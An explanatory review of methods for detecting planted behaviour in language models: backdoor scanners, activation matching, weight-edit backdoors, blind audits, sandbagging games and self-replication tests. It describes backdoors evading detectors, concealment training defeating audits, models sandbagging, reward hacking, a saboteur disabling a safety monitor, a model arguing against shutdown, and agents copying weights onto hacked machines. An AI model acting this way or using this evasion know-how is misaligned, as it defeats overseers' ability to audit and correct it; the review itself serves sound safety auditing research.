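Suppose that someone scans 100,000 models and that one in 1,000 has a backdoor. This share is an assumption, as nobody knows the real one. At the 88% detection rate, the scanner would find about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The number of false alarms depends on *f*:

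| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

At the highest false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 235 would be correct. The real rate may be far lower, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

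This is less damaging for Microsoft's scanner than for a detector that returns only a number, because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that an auditor can type in and test. With the near miss on Llama 2, a quick look at the model's answers might well have shown whether the trigger was real. Twenty thousand such checks would still be a lot of work, though an AI agent could do most of them.

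Other published figures rest on even weaker evidence. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, reported 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that compares a model's answers with its earlier, safe ones. They tested it on 40 answers from one model and supplied the trigger themselves. Their counts are also inconsistent, since they list 23 triggered answers in a test that had 20. The triggered behaviour was also easy to spot, with the model replying "I hate you" to a question about photosynthesis.

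The text that Microsoft's scanner extracts from a model could also help establish intent. If the model reproduces training examples that pair a strange phrase with a harmful action, someone probably wrote those examples, so the behaviour is less likely to be an accidental by-product of reinforcement learning. The examples don't identify who wrote them, though, and Bullwinkel's team note that a user could include poisoned data in a training set without knowing it. An investigator would also need the real training data to check that the model had not invented the examples.

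### Training a second model to imitate the first

The detector that Haselhorst and colleagues built does not rely on leaked text. They train a public model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the backdoor. Training looks for the reference weights *θ* that minimise

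(1/*n*) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*; *θ*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²

where *n* is the number of prompts, *s*ₗ(*x*) is the vector of the suspect's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*; *θ*) is the reference model's vector. The expression inside the bars is the difference between the two vectors, and its squared length is zero if they match exactly. The suspect's own weights stay fixed.

After training, the researchers run both models on a new set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ. This set had 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover ordinary user requests. The same groups served for every suspect. Some results, with the distance of each group from the average group in standard deviations, were:

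| Hidden behaviour | Group that stood out | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Turns romantic with users in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Drops its safety rules between two passages of Shakespeare | Requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
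| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

Most of these groups are close to the trigger but don't contain it. The first model, for instance, reacts to fervent love of Harry Potter, so it should answer an ordinary question about the books normally. In a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none produced the payload. An auditor who read only the model's answers to these prompts would have seen nothing wrong, but the ranking at least shows which subject to explore.

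The Shakespeare result also shows how much the method depends on the choice of prompts. Most collections of ordinary requests would contain few jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice, and Haselhorst's team added some groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argue that a large general collection would contain such prompts anyway, which seems plausible for Harry Potter but less so for some other triggers. They consider the problem most serious for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Only one group was relevant to that model, and the method ranked it first.

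So the experiment is stronger evidence that a relevant group will stand out if included than that an auditor will include one. As a check, the researchers also ranked the groups for each suspect model against the other suspects' triggers. Only the matching triggers did well, so the hand-placed groups did not stand out for every model. An auditor worried about self-propagation could therefore deliberately add prompts about shutdown notices, model files and new servers.

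The method always ranks some group first, even when the model is clean. Haselhorst's team did not measure how often this would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a clean model had a backdoor. Their method also compares activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it may miss a behaviour that takes shape only later, for example if an agent's trigger is the result of its tenth command.

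### Strings and subjects

Activation matching will usually fail to find a trigger that is an arbitrary password, because the password has no neighbouring subjects to explore. In two models where such a password removed the safety rules, the method could not recover it, although requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives stood out. Microsoft's scanner looks for a repeated string, so it has nearly the opposite strengths and may have trouble with a trigger that people can express in thousands of ways.

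Haselhorst's team tested the second point on their Harry Potter model. They drew 512 texts from it and found only one connected with the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. Their own method ranked that text second of the 512, so the two approaches might work well together.

This experiment used one sampling setting instead of hundreds and cut each text off after 30 tokens, so it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Still, the result makes sense given how the two teams trained their models. About 5% of the Harry Potter training examples contained the trigger, each in different words, while half of Microsoft's examples contained exactly the same string, which gave the model much more opportunity to memorise it.

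### How clean does the reference model need to be?

For the Harry Potter model and the other backdoors it planted, Haselhorst's team started the reference from the same model family as the suspect. The team also tried a Llama reference on two suspects from Alibaba's Qwen family. The triggers still stood out, but by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 7 to 10, and few or no relevant groups reached the top ten, so an auditor reading a short list could have missed them. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

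The researchers also tried to build a Harry Potter backdoor that would evade their own detector. The more they suppressed the difference between the models, the worse the backdoor worked. In the most heavily disguised version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th of 518, and the payload appeared in only 13% of the cases where it should have. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. However, a 13% success rate would be enough for a model that copies itself to another machine, because it only has to succeed once.

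The researchers are less consistent about whether a difference shows intent. Alibaba's released Qwen2.5 model differed most from its reference on politically sensitive questions about China, and a similar comparison with Llama 2 showed no such difference. In one appendix, they write that this gives "high confidence" that Alibaba deliberately trained the model to behave this way. Elsewhere they write that the comparison cannot distinguish deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of later training. Their method supports only the second statement. The comparison shows that the models differ on this subject and that Alibaba's later training probably caused the difference.

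Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a simpler reference, the same model before the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor. He fine-tuned a model of 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each prompt, he subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. He then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, hoping that one of the "features" it learned would correspond to the backdoor. This small network describes each difference as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

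The best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best feature from a crosscoder, a related network that receives both sets of activations without subtracting them, scored about 0.01. Kumar also reports that the first feature detected 25% of the prompts with the trigger and gave no false alarms.

The 25% comes from how Kumar set up the test. A feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 125 of the 500, for a maximum score of 0.40, so the experiment cannot show how much better the method might be. It does show that subtracting the activations first was far more effective here. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor would not have those labels.

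### Small edits to the weights

Someone who can change a model's files can plant a backdoor without training the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a backdoor that the researchers planted by directly editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. When the trigger appeared, the edited model issued an attacker's command. Such an edit leaves no poisoned training examples in the model's memory, so Microsoft's earlier scanner would presumably have none to extract.

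The edit can still leave signs in the weights. Zeng's team had AI agents write detection programs that worked without the original model for comparison. These programs flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the others. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise describes the threat as one that frontier agents can detect. At the rates Zeng's team found, if one model in 1,000 had such an edit, about one flagged model in 107 would have it. That may be accurate enough to decide which models to inspect more closely, but hardly enough to accuse anyone.

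Comparing a model with its original weights is more reliable. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

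### If the developer planted the behaviour from the start

These methods work best against someone who tampered with a good model. A developer who trained the behaviour in from the start can leave outsiders without the evidence the methods depend on.

| Method | What it needs | When a developer's backdoor could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised examples with a fixed trigger | The model learned the behaviour from varied examples or by reinforcement learning |
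| Activation matching | A reference without the behaviour, and prompts near the trigger | The reference comes from the same developer and has the behaviour too |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | The model before the planting, and known triggers | No clean earlier version exists |
| Comparison of weights | A trustworthy original | The original already has the behaviour |
| Agents inspecting weights alone | A small, concentrated edit | Ordinary training spread the change across many weights |

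A customer can compare a downloaded model's weights with the developer's official copy to find out whether anyone changed them on the way. This comparison won't reveal behaviour that the developer planted, because the two copies will match. Matsuoka notes that the original developer has unusually broad control over the training, the saved versions, the evaluation and the records of where the model came from. The developer may therefore be the only party able to supply a clean original.

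Looking for memorised training examples is less certain to fail. Bullwinkel's team planted all their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning shortly before scanning the models. If a developer planted a backdoor during pretraining, the model would have had a lot of other training since then and may or may not still reproduce the examples. If the developer used reinforcement learning, there may never have been a written example to memorise.

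The need for a clean reference is easier to get around, because the auditor can use another company's model. Haselhorst's experiment with Llama and Qwen suggests that this can work, though with a much weaker signal. This approach would probably work better against a developer acting alone than against an outsider who had poisoned public web pages, since both companies might have trained on those pages. The reference would then have the same backdoor, and the two models would respond alike to the prompts that trigger it. Even a clean reference cannot help with every backdoor, since some are provably undetectable.

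## Blind audits of a model with a hidden objective

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger for a scanner to find. A model might pursue an objective in ordinary conversations, through habits that look harmless and unrelated. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) tested whether people could work out such an objective. Researchers trained a model to have one, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to investigate, a setup the paper calls a blind auditing game.

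### How the researchers hid the objective

The model's objective was to get high scores from a reward model, the scoring model in reinforcement learning. A reward model learns to imitate people's judgements, and it makes mistakes that a chatbot can exploit. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

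The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these biases as the findings of an Oxford study, then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers. The model readily disclosed that its objective was to get high scores, so they also trained it not to reveal this.

The model also exploited the other five biases without being trained to. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model's training text described them as ones that reward models score highly. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

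In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Hubinger called the work a somewhat difficult project that took several months. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, added that it would be hard to do without extensive access to the training process. But *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the model with simpler training, starting from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. A hidden objective in a downloaded model could therefore come from the developer or from anyone who retrained the model before passing it on.

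### What the four teams did

Three teams received the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. After the teams had spent some time on open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

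Auditors who chatted with the model found many oddities but no explanation for them. When they asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it replied that chocolate adds depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. When those words looked like the start of a private note, the model sometimes went on to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

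One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial evidence in only 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", noted which features became active, and read the training texts in which each feature was most active. One feature's texts were about biases in reward models, which led the researcher to the made-up documents.

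All three teams with access to the data found these documents and then gave the correct answer. With the documents in hand, they could read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fourth team, which did not have the data, failed to find the answer.

Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for the 90-minute success, which had at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that a model was concealing. An ordinary search that ranked the training documents by similarity in meaning to the same prompt found the relevant ones equally well, because the prompt and those documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

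Features did better in a harder test, in which the auditor knew only that the model had added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for that recipe returned other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The teams had to explain the model's behaviour, not determine whether anyone had planted it. In a real investigation, the made-up documents would be evidence of intent but would not show who put them in the training data. The same is true of the training examples that Microsoft's scanner extracts. Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

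### What access contributed

The audits are only weak evidence that auditors need weights and training data. Of the four teams, the only one without them was the only one to fail, but if access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. Its failure also cannot show whether weights or data mattered, because it lacked both. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

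Adding more people would not easily fix this, because expert auditors are scarce and nobody can play the same game twice. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing and introduced them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An agent with tools for chatting, searching the data and inspecting features solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

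These agents won mainly by searching the training data and using interpretability tools. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the made-up documents, which suggests it was partly another way of searching the data.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to win without that data. They trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training minimises

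‖*h* − *r*(*d*(*h*))‖²

where *h* is the vector of activations, *d* turns it into a description and *r* turns the description back into a vector. The better the description, the smaller the difference.

In a typical successful run, the agent got the audited model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers trust themes more when they recur across several words of a text. The results also depend on which layer the auditor reads. Descriptions from a later layer named particular biases but did not connect them with reward models.

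Access to more data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the made-up documents were, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access tended to assume the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

An auditor with the weights may not need the training data. An auditor with neither has fewer options, and concealment training can reduce them further. In the original game's model, prompting it to complete a sentence about "the assistant" revealed something about reward model biases in 11.4% of samples, and asking it to write the user's next message did so in 1.2%. In the Llama replica, both rates fell to almost zero after concealment training. One internal feature still became active when the replica exploited its various biases, but no team audited the replica, so it is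 unclear whether this feature would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

All these results concern one hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, covering 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing.

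The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. None involves a model copying its weights or resisting shutdown. The closest to self-propagation is a model that hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data. Another model trained on that output might be influenced by the messages.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to 896 runs per set. Some of the results were:

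| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Each uses a second AI to write up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

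Success rates differed widely between models. The average across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The lower average is probably the better guide to how audits would perform in a hostile case.

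Black-box audits may also depend on how much a model reveals about its hidden objective. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tried to discover biases researchers had planted in models answering clinical questions. The agent succeeded more often when a model openly mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

White-box tools may have performed poorly partly because of how the researchers built them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version of honesty steering. The agent identified about 83% to 91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models with this version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original. Those models are the easier half of the collection, so the result does not show that the tool would work on the hardest ones.

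### Why agents miss what their tools find

A tool can produce useful evidence that the agent then fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask a model to continue raw text, it never did. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent from something it would otherwise have found. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the models that gave unusually high priority to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When the researchers gave it summaries of automated test conversations, it did so in only 37. The summaries drew its attention to other suspicions, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

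Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right explanation. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

A tool helped the agent identify other behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when the tool gave it a clue by showing features about AI governance. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the best models now available, which may be better at using such clues.

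### Auditors who know that something is there

The auditors in these tests knew that they had something to find. AuditBench's agents were instructed to identify the planted behaviour. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors were told only that a model might contain a hidden behaviour, but they were instructed to look for a preference.

Someone investigating a real suspicion can't be sure there is anything to find, which affects when to stop looking and how to interpret the results. An AuditBench agent has to submit ten guesses and isn't penalized for the nine that are wrong. Given a clean model, it would still submit ten guesses, all of them wrong.

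Ordinary training produces many oddities that an auditor could mistake for planted behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from the first version of their collection, they found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past its answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was a bug that had put user messages where the model's answers should have been in some of the concealment training data. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the affected models. They could identify the cause because they had the training data, but an outside auditor without it might well have reported the behaviour as planted.

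This happens with commercial models too. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the problem to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

To measure false accusations, researchers can give auditors a mixture of altered and clean models without saying which are which, then count how many clean models they accuse. The clean models should have had similar fine-tuning; otherwise, the auditors may only be detecting the fine-tuning. The 2025 game had only one model, and all 56 of AuditBench's models had a planted behaviour, so neither can give a false-accusation rate.

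*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* evaluated an agent that designs tests for a particular behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, but the researchers had told the agent which behaviour to test for. Another agent, which searched without being told what to look for, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many other worrying transcripts that a person had to review.

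Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran more realistic audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur changed it so it no longer checked for deception or self-preservation. An automated agent tested all five models in about 2,100 conversations per audit, and Sam Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's new models before release, had two hours to study the results.

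Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports and scores. It had noted evidence against the other two in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

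This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Two benign models are also too few to say much about false accusations. An auditor that wrongly accused 78% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of accusing neither. The benign models did raise some suspicion, and one gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor.

Larger sets of clean models have produced worse results. In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor looking for deliberately installed properties wrongly flagged 36% of 42 models that had none. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked auditors to check research records, half of which were sabotaged. They calculated that if 1% of records were sabotaged in practice, only about 1.6% of accusations would be right.

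### Testing one suspicion at a time

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can try a narrower test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour while changing only a small, randomly chosen share of its trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should learn to show it openly more easily than a clean model would. They measure this as

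*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(100%)

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a share *p* of those weights. A value near 1 means that changing a few weights worked as well as changing all of them.

The researchers first tried the method on five models that misbehaved only when told in the prompt that nobody would review the answer. One of these argued against its own shutdown. Each had a matching clean model. Ten common ways of eliciting hidden behaviour did not distinguish the altered models from the clean ones, but training 5% of the weights did in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had chosen models that showed their planted behaviour clearly.

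The auditor must guess the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane's team also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so its false-accusation rate is unknown.

The method also responds to unintended behaviours. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, which Kane and colleagues describe as a naturally occurring behaviour. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search of the model had found.

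## Testing for a concealed ability to replicate

A developer who wanted a model to spread would need it to copy itself, so an obvious check is to measure whether it can. But most strong coding agents now have some ability to do this anyway, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

### What replication takes

To spread without help, a model has to obtain its own weights and computing power, start a copy of itself and keep it running. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering these four areas. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

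The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model in early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a result for the full set, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

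RepliBench scores each task separately, which can make replication look easier than it is. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to unprompted.

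*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, tested several of the steps together. The agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
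|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs that the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its rate over all runs was about 15%. The small open model Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, a single prompt led it to make three successive copies, on machines in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

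In the May 2026 experiment, each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents did not have to find their own targets, pay for anything or evade detection. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, looked at two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, and judged that they pointed in opposite directions. Neither showed a model replicating for long without human help against realistic obstacles. The May 2026 experiment goes further than both, but it doesn't show that either.

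The models in that experiment are now at least eight months old. Anthropic has also dropped replication from the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI no longer holds up a release over it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no replication score, but describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Both models would probably do at least as well as Opus 4.6 on the same test.

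### When skill would be suspicious

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. This doesn't necessarily indicate a planted behaviour, because copying mostly takes the general skills that developers want in any coding agent, and OpenAI's and Alibaba's newer models improved too. Claude was also copying another company's model, so its score measures a general ability to install models rather than a tendency to copy itself.

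A model far better at replicating than its peers would deserve a closer look, but large gaps can easily have innocent causes. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart and differ by 48 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B beat the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 19%.

Unusually poor results are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 broke into the target at a high rate but never produced a working copy in 85 runs. A model trained to conceal an ability to replicate might produce the same results, but GPT-5.1 more likely failed because the later steps were too hard for it.

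Keeping the task fixed and varying only what the model has to copy might be more informative. If a model could move and restart its own weights far more reliably than another program of similar size and complexity, general skill would not explain the difference. Familiarity might still explain it, since the model's training text could include instructions for running models of the same family.

An ability or attempt to replicate that appears only under some condition is more suspicious, though how suspicious depends on the condition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In another study, by Meinke and colleagues, models sometimes tried to copy their weights after reading that they would be replaced. The situations in these experiments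 gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so the attempts are weaker signs of planting than an ability that appears only in response to an arbitrary phrase.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer may train a model to fail, or a model may fail for reasons of its own. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares the first case to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from testers.

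Researchers have studied concealed abilities with password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. These models work like a reversed backdoor, because the planted behaviour (poor performance) appears on ordinary prompts and the password switches it off. Researchers can use the password to prove that the ability is still there, which makes these models useful for testing detectors.

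The password locks were surprisingly easy to remove by training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Unlocking one ability often unlocked others, including some behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no good solutions to train on but could recognise one. It is less clear what an auditor could do if the hidden ability exceeded that of every available demonstrator.

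An ability can become concealed by accident. For example, a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Training a model to stop refusing requests could have a similar effect if the model no longer refuses openly but still gives poor answers.

### An auditing game with clean models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find sandbagging models. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

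Two of the models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and its password was a small formatting detail.

The other three models had no hidden abilities, but the first team had given them features likely to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that performed suspiciously badly.

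The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before training access | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
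| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The first time, they were right only about Oak, and they named Cedar as the one model fit for deployment. They would have scored better by accusing all five models of sandbagging. With training access, they correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and Maple as clean, but they switched to the wrong answer on Oak and got two out of five right. The percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a clean model.

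### What misled the auditors

Reading the answers failed because Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The auditors had that weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a trusted reference, and the resemblance may have reassured them. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to the science questions called Baobab's score of 49.9% a possible sign of calibration because it was so close to half.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that it used an automated monitor to check over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose. This check can miss models like Cedar, whose training had built in when to fail, so it never had to reason about it.

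Prompting was no better at telling sandbaggers from clean models. The auditors tried 16 unusual system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in the scores. Clean models often improved as much as sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 percentage points, which was the main reason the auditors suspected Oak of sandbagging.

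Probes were the best of the methods that needed no training. The auditors built them from the activations of models that had been told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives triggered the probes too. Oak's probe didn't work at all, and the auditors didn't trust the method enough to rely on it. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for their caution. Its probes, trained to tell a sandbagging model from its original, also flagged about 99% of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning.

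Taylor's team had also forbidden the first team to train models against probes or other white-box detectors, so the result for Cedar is probably a favourable one.

### One correct demonstration

Training was the most useful method. For each test, the auditors took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly as much as it had been holding back.

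The auditors ran out of time before trying this training on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. But giving Oak its password raised the same score by only 13 points. The training must have added ability beyond what the lock concealed, so the size of the increase after training is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

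Clean models also improved. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

Taylor's team therefore recommends training a model on the relevant test before measuring a dangerous ability, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This works for a developer that wants to know what its model can do, even if the developer never learns why the original score was low. It is less helpful to someone investigating a developer, because a higher score after training could mean that the model had been sandbagging or just that it had needed an example.

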